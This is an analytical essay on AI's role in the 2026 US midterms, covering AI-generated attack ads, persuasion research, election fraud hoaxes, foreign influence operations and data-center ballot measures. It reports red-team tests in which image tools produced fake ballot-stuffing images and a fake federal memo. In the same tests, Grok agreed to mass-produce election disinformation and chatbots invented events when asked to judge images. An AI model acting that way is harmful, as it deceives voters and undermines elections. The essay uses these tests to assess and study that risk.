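Both sides also used AI in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, according to Axios. The best-known ad there showed Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, in a three-way romance with the Democrats Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It opened with a notice that it was satire and made using AI. When both sides use AI, the losing side will have used it whatever effect the ads had, so a writer can always find an example of failure.

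Some sponsors of AI-generated ads very likely won in November, too. Democrats' 13 percent share comes to about 38 ads, and it would be strange if none of them supported a winner in such a good year for the party. Some of the roughly 237 Republican ads probably supported winners as well, since Republicans held on to 173 House seats. Wright doesn't match the ads to the results, and until someone does, we won't know what share of the sponsors lost or whether it was higher than for similar candidates who avoided AI.

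People seem to have disliked some ads regardless of who won the race. During a Republican runoff for lieutenant governor of Alabama, Wes Allen ran an ad in which an AI-generated raccoon claimed to live with Allen's opponent, John Wahl, and sleep in his bed. The Washington Examiner wrote that the ad failed to catch on and that many people called it creepy. People's reactions are closer than a vote count to what "resonate" ought to mean, but this account is one outlet's impression.

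### What experiments have found

Researchers usually test whether a message persuades people by showing it to one random group, showing something else to another, and comparing their answers. They have run many such tests on AI-written text and chatbots, but published tests of AI-generated video ads, the kind Wright is writing about, are much harder to find.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) bears on whether voters reject AI as such. Participants read AI-written messages about public policies. One group saw a label saying that AI had written the message, another a label naming a human author, and a third no label. The labels changed who people thought had written the message. Without a label, 39 percent thought a human had written it, 31 percent thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

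The labels made little difference to persuasion. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect of the message by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The experiment found no sign that people discount a political message when they learn it came from AI, although the data don't rule out a reduction of about a point.

Age was a partial exception. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points (interval −5.80 to −0.46). This matters for elections because older people vote at higher rates. However, the researchers checked five characteristics, and the age result was only just statistically significant after they corrected for this.

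The experiment is weak evidence against the idea that voters were punishing AI itself. It has little bearing on "Bonkers Bichler", because a written policy argument looks the same whether or not AI wrote it, while AI can be a video's most noticeable feature. Viewers who disliked Lee's ad may also have objected more to the insult than to the use of AI.

An ad can also persuade people and still damage the campaign that ran it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which covers the United States and Britain, treats persuasion and "AI penalties" as separate subjects. In Lee's case, a voter might decide that Bichler was too left-wing but also think less of Lee for using AI to say so. The election result would combine the two effects, and nobody could separate them by looking at it.

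### How to find out

A direct test of an ad like Lee's would need three groups of viewers. One would watch the AI-generated version, another would watch the same script performed by an actor on a yoga mat without AI, and the third would watch an unrelated commercial. Comparing the AI group with the unrelated-commercial group would show whether the ad swayed any viewers, and comparing the two versions of the ad would show whether the AI helped or hurt.

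The main difficulty is that small effects take large experiments to detect. Suppose the AI-generated ad shifts the margin by two points, as in the example above, so that one viewer in a hundred changes sides. If researchers only asked people how they would vote after watching, they would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. An effect three times as large would need about 4,400 in each. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore not prove that the ad was ineffective.

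Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking participants the same questions before and after they see a message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did this in three randomized experiments, measuring attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation or a fixed AI-written message. The same design would work for ads, but it would still measure the immediate responses of people who had to watch the ad. Lee's ad came out about ten weeks before the election, and any effect it had in August may have worn off by November.

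Another approach uses existing ads. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) presents a method for estimating how one feature of a campaign video affects viewers' ratings as they watch, while adjusting for the video's content and tone. The feature studied was whether the candidate appeared on screen. Researchers could try the same method with AI-generated imagery as the feature.

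The adjustment would be essential. Campaigns use AI almost exclusively in attack ads, according to the Washington Examiner's June article, so an unadjusted comparison of AI-generated ads with all others would mostly compare attack ads with positive ones. The paper on video features describes a similar problem with candidate appearances. It cites research on ads from 2000 to 2006, which found that candidates were less likely to show their own faces in attack ads, apparently to avoid a backlash.

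A fair comparison of election results can also help. A researcher could match Republicans backed by AI-generated ads with Republicans who weren't, in districts with similar past votes, similar spending and the same kind of incumbent. If the two groups lost about the same amount of ground compared with 2024, the ads probably made little difference on average. If the AI group did clearly worse, Wright's claim would have real support. Campaigns that choose AI may still differ in ways the researcher can't see, such as having worse managers.

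Comparing counties on either side of a television market boundary is a stricter test. Two neighboring counties in the same congressional district can belong to different markets, so voters choosing between the same candidates may see different ads. If an AI-generated ad ran in only one of the markets, a difference in how far the two counties' votes moved would be better evidence of the ad's effect than the result for the whole district. Conventional ads would also have to be similar in both markets, which is a hard condition to meet.

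Campaigns may already have better evidence, since some test ads on panels of voters before paying to air them, but they rarely publish the results. Republican sponsors kept buying AI-generated ads through October, which is weak evidence that the people with access to private tests didn't think the ads were failing. The evidence is weak because campaigns also copy each other, and a cheap ad doesn't have to be very good to seem worth running.

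## Whether the feared deception happened

Before the vote, researchers and journalists feared that people would use AI to fabricate evidence of election fraud, that foreign governments would use it for propaganda, and that politicians would escape embarrassment by calling genuine recordings fake. Fraud hoaxes circulated on election day and afterwards, but they relied mostly on ordinary material, such as an old news photograph or a misread database. Most of the available information about foreign operations comes from October, and the clearest examples of genuine material being dismissed as AI date from 2024.

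### The warnings

*AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (The Fulcrum, 2026) notes that the experts who expected a wave of fakes before the 2024 election also warned of fabricated evidence of fraud. PolitiFact concluded that AI did not drive the invented story about pet-eating, one of the main falsehoods in the weeks before the election. It also wrote that the fake Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, so expense can't explain the lack of imitators, but the $6 million fine facing the consultant who commissioned it might.

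The warnings returned in the autumn of 2026. Padmanabhan's *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms* (2026) appeared a week before the vote. On November 2, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, said AI-driven disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds". Its main evidence was WMP's count of AI-generated ads, which did not measure how many were deceptive. Xinhua also had an interest in the subject, since people familiar with US intelligence were accusing China of running influence campaigns around the same election.

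Other warnings relied on tests of AI tools. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), an excerpt from an article in The Atlantic, calls the results of one set of tests "ominous". Chatbots had produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and of FBI agents investigating a voter registration group. The pictures closely match images from a study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, so both warnings may be based on the same tests.

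### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center ran its study between February and August 2026 and repeated parts of it in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers presented six chatbots with well-known false claims about elections, including claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure.

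Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) is an interview with Lawrence Norden, a Brennan Center vice president who worked on the study. Norden said the result surprised him, because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with whoever is asking. The chatbots in the study often praised the user's patriotism and sympathized with their suspicions, but still presented the facts. Norden thinks this works better on a suspicious person than calling them an idiot.

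The details were much less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations, so about one in six had both. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that, according to Norden, the Trump administration had taken down.

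*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, supports the main result. No model tested affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time. However, Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 percent of the misleading claims, and Google's Gemini did so for 18 percent.

The Brennan researchers then tried to make false evidence with AI tools, and every tool they tested produced some convincing fakes. These included a depiction of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk. Elon Musk's Grok agreed, and responded that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity.

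The researchers also showed the chatbots the false material and asked whether it was authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some made up an event and claimed the picture showed it.

A California law that took effect in August requires AI companies to label generated images with data showing their origin. Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reports that most chatbots were not checking for these labels in early October. Norden explained that the law does not require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools.

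*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the October repeat covered six image generators and that only one company had made real safety improvements. That company was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round but now consistently answered with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

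These tests establish what someone could make with little effort. They can't show how many people did so, or whether anyone believed the result.

### Fabricated evidence of fraud

*How LA County registrar's office fights election misinformation* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the office, which runs the county's elections, answered false claims as they appeared during the June primary and used the experience to prepare for November. One of the rumors was that Kobe Bryant, the basketball player who died in 2020, had voted.

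Another claim, spread in posts on X, was that Spencer Pratt, the mayoral candidate from the Batman video, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late-night update. McCullough (2026), in *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero votes*, traced this to a lag in the Associated Press's automated data, which briefly updated some candidates' totals before Pratt's. The complete data gave him 21,870 votes in an election night update. According to an account in the Miami Herald, the same lag affected a newspaper's results system, which a minute later picked up new votes for Pratt and none for his main rivals. That would have looked like fraud in his favor. A spokesman for the registrar said every update had included votes for Pratt, and Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist, reached the same conclusion in his own analysis.

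The best-documented hoax of election day was about Houston. A post on X on November 3 said the FBI had raided a storage locker and found more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all marked for Democrats. *FBI Did NOT Find More Than 20,000 Fraudulent Ballots in Houston* (2026), by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, quotes the FBI's reply that "no election-related operation occurred". The story came from an account under the name Jonathan Gregory. The account's Facebook page lists the owner as a comedian and gives a birth date of April 1, but some of the creator's accounts carry no comedy notice.

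People shared the post nearly 10,000 times, according to Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻's roundup of election rumors, *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026). Its pictures showed ballots from San Francisco and an FBI vehicle marked as belonging to the Atlanta office. Those details suggest that the post reused photographs from elsewhere, though an image generator could also make such mistakes.

Four days later, a second story under the Gregory name claimed that federal agents were seizing vote-counting machines in Texas and Arizona. Lead Stories' *FBI, DHS Did NOT Seize Voting Machines In Texas And Arizona* (2026) matched the story's main picture to an Associated Press photograph of a real FBI search in Fulton County, Georgia, in January.

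The other rumors involved even less fabrication. CCTV's roundup includes the case of a Texan who received a text reminding his grandfather, dead for 16 years, to vote. County records showed a living voter in his forties with the same name, and the sender had used the wrong phone number. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence Texas Opened Major Investigation Into 30,000 Cases Of Voter Fraud* (2026) found no official announcement or established news report to support this claim, which spread after the vote. Later in November, activists pointed to changes in Texas voter records as proof that ballots had vanished and reappeared in the state's primaries. Lead Stories' *Texas Primaries Did NOT Show Voter ID Numbers, Ballots Vanishing and Reappearing* (2026) explains that the changes were in voter data the state had released at different times.

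Norden predicted in August that rumors about the 2026 results would repeat the themes of earlier elections, and these rumors did. Their familiarity may explain why the hoaxers made so little visible use of AI. People who already believe that officials stuff ballot boxes don't need a convincing forgery, and an old photograph with a new caption takes seconds to post. A chatbot may have written some of the text, but nobody could tell that by reading it.

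These cases are still a poor basis for concluding that AI-made fraud evidence was rare. Most of the checks come from one outlet, and fact-checkers usually pick claims that have spread in public, so they would miss a fake that circulated only in private group chats. They are also better equipped to catch old photographs than newly generated images. Lead Stories found the Georgia picture with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies, and a newly generated image has none. The Brennan tests suggest that asking a chatbot about such an image wouldn't help much.

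### Foreign operations

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg article from mid-October, reported that all three countries were using AI in disinformation efforts before the midterms. It cited independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence. Russian operations tried to discredit members of Congress who supported Ukraine, Chinese operations targeted races that mattered for US policy toward China, and Iranian operations tried to weaken faith in the electoral system. The sources knew of no attempt to interfere with voting infrastructure or vote counts.

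The article's headline is stronger than its evidence about AI in the midterms. Influence campaigns aimed at American voters were under way, and foreign operators had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns abroad. But Drozdiak reported that it was unclear whether these operators were using those tactics against the midterms.

OpenAI's October report on the operations it had disrupted also describes deception that was not mainly about American politics. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names, and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The stories deceived editors and readers, but they focused on the Iran war, and only some dealt with American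 politics. A Russian operation in the same report used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank, whose employees didn't know whom they were working for. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

Researchers also feared that foreign governments would plant falsehoods for chatbots to repeat. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false narratives from foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did worse, but still rejected them more often than not. CASM Technology, a research company, reported in July that chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

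The studies used different questions, so their results can both be right. Chatbots seem to do well on old claims with plenty of published rebuttals. They are more likely to repeat propaganda when little else is available on a subject. The Global Disinformation Index, another research group, described this weakness in October.

All of this evidence comes from before the vote, so it can't show what foreign operators did in the final weeks. Finding out may take a long time. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disabled accounts that used Claude to make content for Russian state media. Some of that content amplified false claims about Moldova's president before a 2025 parliamentary election.

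Fewer officials were looking for deception than in earlier elections. The Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. Norden said the federal cybersecurity agency had also stopped much of the training and free help it gave election officials, and that the government had withdrawn support for a network that shared information about threats. States took over some of the work.

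AI companies did some of the monitoring themselves. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reported on election day that the leading developers had set up special operations for the vote. A company can usually see how people use its own products, but not what an operator does with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

The loss of investigators probably makes a lack of reported incidents less reassuring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 50 percent chance of a serious AI-assisted foreign operation in the last weeks of the campaign. If investigators had an 80 percent chance of exposing such an operation within a month, a month without any exposure should lower that estimate to about 17 percent. If they had only a 30 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 41 percent. Nobody has published a detection rate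 for 2026, but it was probably lower than it would have been with the federal units still in place.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are common. A politician caught on tape, for example, can say that AI made the recording. Voters know that AI can do this, so some may believe the denial or decide they can't tell whether it's true.

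The 2024 campaign had two well-known examples of politicians blaming AI. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, suggested that AI was behind evidence linking him to old comments on a pornographic website. PolitiFact cites an expert who told a local television station that this would be "nearly impossible". Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Michigan was AI-made. The Atlantic Council (2024) considered this an unusual use of the tactic because Trump was "denying evidence of his opponent's popularity" rather than evidence of his own misconduct.

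Neither example shows that the denial worked, and Robinson's defeat doesn't show that his denial failed. To establish a liar's dividend, a researcher would have to show that the material was genuine and that the denial made people less likely to believe it.

The November fact-checks described above all deal with false stories that people presented as true, and none with a genuine recording that somebody dismissed as AI. This is weak evidence of how often such denials happened, because fact-checkers can notice a viral hoax more easily than a false denial, which may be one sentence in a candidate's reply to a local reporter. Disproving a denial can also require the original file or a witness.

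AI tools offer voters little help in judging whether a politician's denial is true. A chatbot that can't recognize its own images is not reliable for this purpose. Labels on AI-generated images don't solve the problem either, because an unlabeled image could be a real photograph or a fake whose label somebody removed.

In one ad, an AI-generated James Talarico read out his real posts. A candidate shown in such an ad can truthfully say that the video is fake, and a viewer who hears only that may conclude that the quotations are fake too.

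## Whether voters gave a mandate to regulate AI

The election results are strong evidence that most Americans don't want a data center near their homes, but much weaker evidence that voters want stricter regulation of AI itself or that AI decided who controls Congress. Articles that describe the election as a defeat for AI often draw national conclusions about the technology from local votes about data centers, with little evidence to connect the two.

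### How commentators make the claim

In The Intercept, Mansoor wrote that the data center buildout had suffered a resounding defeat "at all levels of government". Mansoor cited dozens of local restrictions passed by voters, wins by data center critics in important races, and polls showing wide opposition. The article says the towns "voted directly on their AI concerns", although the ballot questions were about zoning, land and electricity. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that blocking data centers gave people a tangible way to fight back against the industry.

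Truthdig's *AI's No-Good, Very Bad Election* (2026) says voters rejected Silicon Valley's data center push "from sea to shining sea". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) is more careful, describing Democratic victories in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Michigan but conceding that statewide and national campaigns rarely depend on a single issue.

*Voters Lead a Backlash Against the Oligarchy* (Baratta and Wimbish, 2026), in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, treats data centers as one issue in a broader revolt against the rich. Its most prominent example is a Montana initiative to bar corporations from funding campaigns, which won more than 65 percent of about 454,000 votes. It also mentions that Californians voted down Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, a result that doesn't fit this account very well.

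Other articles claim that the issue helped Democrats win, including Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) in TIME and *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) in Talking Points Memo. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, calls the opposition a "moral panic" but still argues that it hurt Trump's party.

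### The ballot measures

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 40 defeats for data centers in 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) divides these defeats into 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that passed and 13 proposals favorable to data centers that failed. The 27 include five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.

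*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives a higher count of 46 out of 47. Alex Lundry built the online tracker that Mansoor cites. Most of the difference seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia counts three. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) also reports 46 out of 47, but that is Ballotpedia's total for the whole year, including six votes before November.

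The table shows some of the November results. The vote shares are from Lundry, except those for Joliet and Chouteau Township, which are from local reports collected by Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

| Place | What voters decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morgan County, Illinois | Whether to restrict data centers | 88% for restricting them |
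| Perry, Ohio | Requiring a bond from large data centers that seek tax breaks | 87% in favor |
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Advisory question on supporting data center development | 83% against |
| Alhambra, California | Locking in the city's ban | 83% in favor, with ballots still being counted |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings of about 546 acres for data centers | About 80% against |
| Ashville, Ohio | Village terms for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% against |
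| Joliet, Illinois | Advisory question on approving AI data centers | Nearly 80% against |
| Grove City, Ohio | Requiring a public vote on very large developments | 55% in favor |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Adopting zoning, which would give the township a say over a planned data center | 53% in favor |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Requiring an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects | About 75% against |

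The restrictive side lost only in Harwood. Only 430 people voted there, and the proposal didn't use the words "data center". Across the country, Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76 percent when the ballot language named data centers and 64 percent when it didn't. Opposition averaged 81 percent on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centers and 79 percent in votes on specific projects. The restrictive side averaged 51 percent on five measures that only set up a process, such as a review or a citywide vote.

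This pattern weakens the claim of a mandate, because review processes were the least popular kind of measure and resemble AI regulation more than a ban on a particular building does. But five measures are too few to prove much, and some would also have applied to factories and housing.

The places that voted weren't typical of the country either. Many of these measures reached the ballot because residents were already organizing against a project, as in Wilmington, where opponents collected signatures to challenge the rezonings. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and a single campaign, Conserve Ohio, supported ten of them. Lundry's 47 measures drew about 260,000 voters in total, while the 2018 and 2022 midterms each drew more than 100 million.

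National polls suggest that the bias doesn't matter much for the narrow conclusion about local data centers. NBC's and CBS's exit polls both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in Ohio by Bowling Green State University, in which 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

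Earlier votes in the year went the same way. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require public approval for large tax-financing districts, which cities also use for data centers, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centers in Monterey Park, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026). McCauley lists four more measures for December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota. The two in Arkansas concern bonds to finance a project, so rejecting them would not directly stop its construction.

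### Candidates who ran against data centers

Texas is the most striking case. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wants the state to end its sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock says the exemption is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner in 40 years, has promised to support communities fighting data center projects.

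Talarico's proposal is about state tax, on which a US senator has no vote, and none of the three positions is a plan to regulate AI models. In the governor's race, a Texan who wanted data center construction to slow down could have voted for either candidate. Abbott had promoted Texas to the industry for years, but in August he paused permits for new data centers pending an audit, as Waldman (2026) reported at the time in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*.

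In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in ads and beat him by about five points. According to Lundry, a memo from Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. The new governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause in data center construction. Georgia Democrats also won control of the state's utility commission, in a campaign where electricity bills were a major issue. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat while supporting a local moratorium on data centers and federal regulation of them.

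These candidates also campaigned on many other issues. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes tough positions on data centers as "woven into the platforms" of Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Including these positions in a winning platform does not show that anyone voted for the candidate because of them.

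Some evidence suggests that campaigning on the issue didn't help. Reason cites an analysis of ad data in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before the vote, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason attributes the weaker results to Republicans also turning against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to use the issue. In either case, the ad data doesn't show that the issue won seats.

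### AI-industry money

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network, favors regulation.

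The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. These figures come from campaign finance records that Sledge (2026) analyzed before the election in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and that Bot Mutiny summarized in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher. Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised AI's profile as an issue.

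Bores's defeat is not good evidence that voters opposed regulating AI, since they had many possible reasons to prefer Lasher. For the same reason, the industry's losses in November do not necessarily show that voters wanted regulation.

Leading the Future was less active in the fall. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races but still had $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. After the vote, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans these groups supported had lost too. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans also lost in many places where AI money played no part.

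A much larger figure, $250 million, combines AI groups with the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that these groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. Across the 12 races, they had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides.

Most of this was crypto money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) puts crypto's share of the total at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. The combined losses are therefore weak evidence of how AI money performed. White also points out that both industries' super PACs backed candidates who were going to win anyway, so their overall win rates aren't informative either.

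### How much AI mattered to voters

Estimates of the share of voters who cared about AI or data centers when they voted range from 1 percent to 57 percent, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. Lundry gives the results from NBC's exit poll, the Associated Press and the polling firm TrueDot. Reason gives NBC's October result.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
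| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | About 80,000 voters in all 50 states | AI data centers as a factor in the vote | About 1 in 4 crucial |
| NBC poll, October | Voters, before the election | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October 29 | 1,952 registered voters, before the election | Most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
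| Cygnal | Voters, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives the AP sample size. The 1 percent result is from Cygnal, a Republican firm, and came out at a Newsweek event a week after the vote. Mills doesn't report the Cygnal poll's sample size or exact question, so its result deserves less weight than the others.

NBC and AP let people rate each issue separately, so one voter could call several crucial. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent of voters said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement, compared with 56 percent for AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues that highly. Reason's subheading, that a majority of voters called data centers "a top issue", makes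 the 56 percent sound more impressive than it is.

TrueDot also tested how the wording of the question affected the answers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all. Thirty-three percent said yes, and TrueDot asked only those people how much.

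OpenAI paid for the survey and has an obvious interest in a low number, which is a reason for caution about the 3 percent. But that interest doesn't easily explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample. The direct question probably encourages people to say the issue had some influence, while the two-step version may miss some people who would have reported a small influence if offered a scale. The true share is hard to determine, but data centers were clearly a secondary issue for most voters.

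### Whether the issue moved votes between the parties

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted Democratic. CBS News (2026) also reports that opponents of local data centers in Ohio voted for Brown. We would expect these voting patterns even if the issue hadn't changed any votes.

The CBS exit poll found that 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If each party's voters held the same views as its supporters, and Democrats won the vote by 57 percent to 43, roughly the national result, about 76 percent of all voters would oppose one, the same as in the actual poll. Democrats would have won 65 percent of those opponents even if nobody chose a party because of data centers.

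NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. The figure comes from a poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an advocacy group. It doesn't show how many votes the issue won them, because Democrats probably had an advantage on many subjects in a year when voters were turning against Republicans.

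Data centers could have added roughly three points to the Democrats' 14-point margin in the national House vote. This estimate assumes that the 3 percent of voters who called data centers their most important issue all voted Democratic because of it, and would otherwise have split evenly. Three points would be enough to decide some close races, but Democrats would still have won the national vote by about 11 points without the issue. The effect could be larger if data centers also swayed people who ranked them second or third, or smaller if many of the 3 percent were going to vote Democratic anyway.

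The main rival explanation is the economy. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. Reason describes Trump and the Republicans as unpopular "on just about every dimension".

Defenders of the data center explanation reasonably reply that the cost of living and data centers aren't separate issues. Many people blame data centers for higher electricity prices, so a voter who tells a pollster "cost of living" may be thinking partly of a nearby data center. In University of Houston polling cited by Lundry, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Lundry describes data centers as the part of the affordability problem that people could see and vote against.

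This reply gives data centers a larger role in the result but weakens the case for a mandate to regulate AI. If voters were mainly angry about electricity bills, a rule that makes data centers pay for their own power and grid connections might satisfy them, even if it didn't regulate how companies build or use AI models.

### From data centers to AI itself

None of the November measures that Bonatesta lists dealt with AI model safety, chatbots, deepfakes or job losses. Treating them as votes for AI regulation means assuming that people who oppose data centers also object to AI. There is evidence for and against that assumption.

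When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent AI harms. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collected 10,202 public comments from local government meetings in 2026 and found that four out of five didn't mention AI. Water use was the most common concern. People who speak at these meetings aren't a representative sample, but they are usually the most committed opponents, and they can explain their concerns in their own words. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reached a similar conclusion from polls.

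Opposition to data centers also rises the closer they are to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Someone who objects to AI itself has no obvious reason to mind a data center less when it is in another state.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a pre-election CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But only 29 percent of the same group would support a data center within 10 miles of their home.

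On the other side, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a pre-election essay, argues that data centers combine things people distrust, including AI, big technology companies and big money. On this view, complaints about water or noise are partly a respectable way to express a wider dislike. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek event, thought people's objections to data centers were reasonable but that broader anxieties about AI also shaped how they saw the facilities. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal had heard focus group participants call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance.

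Polls about local data centers can't easily separate attitudes toward AI from attitudes toward the buildings. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, for example, asked people whether they would favor or oppose a new data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology". Democrats, independents and Republicans were all mostly opposed, but an opponent could have been objecting to the AI, the building or both.

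More direct evidence suggests that people want stricter rules. In September, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase. In the CNBC poll, most MAGA supporters preferred that development continue while Congress works on regulations, an option that assumes some regulation is coming. The voters in Cygnal's survey wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centers.

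Voters in both parties are concerned about AI, which makes the issue more useful to lawmakers who want to pass a bill, since any federal law will need Republican votes. This shared concern also makes AI a weaker explanation for a Democratic victory. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data center and still voted Republican.

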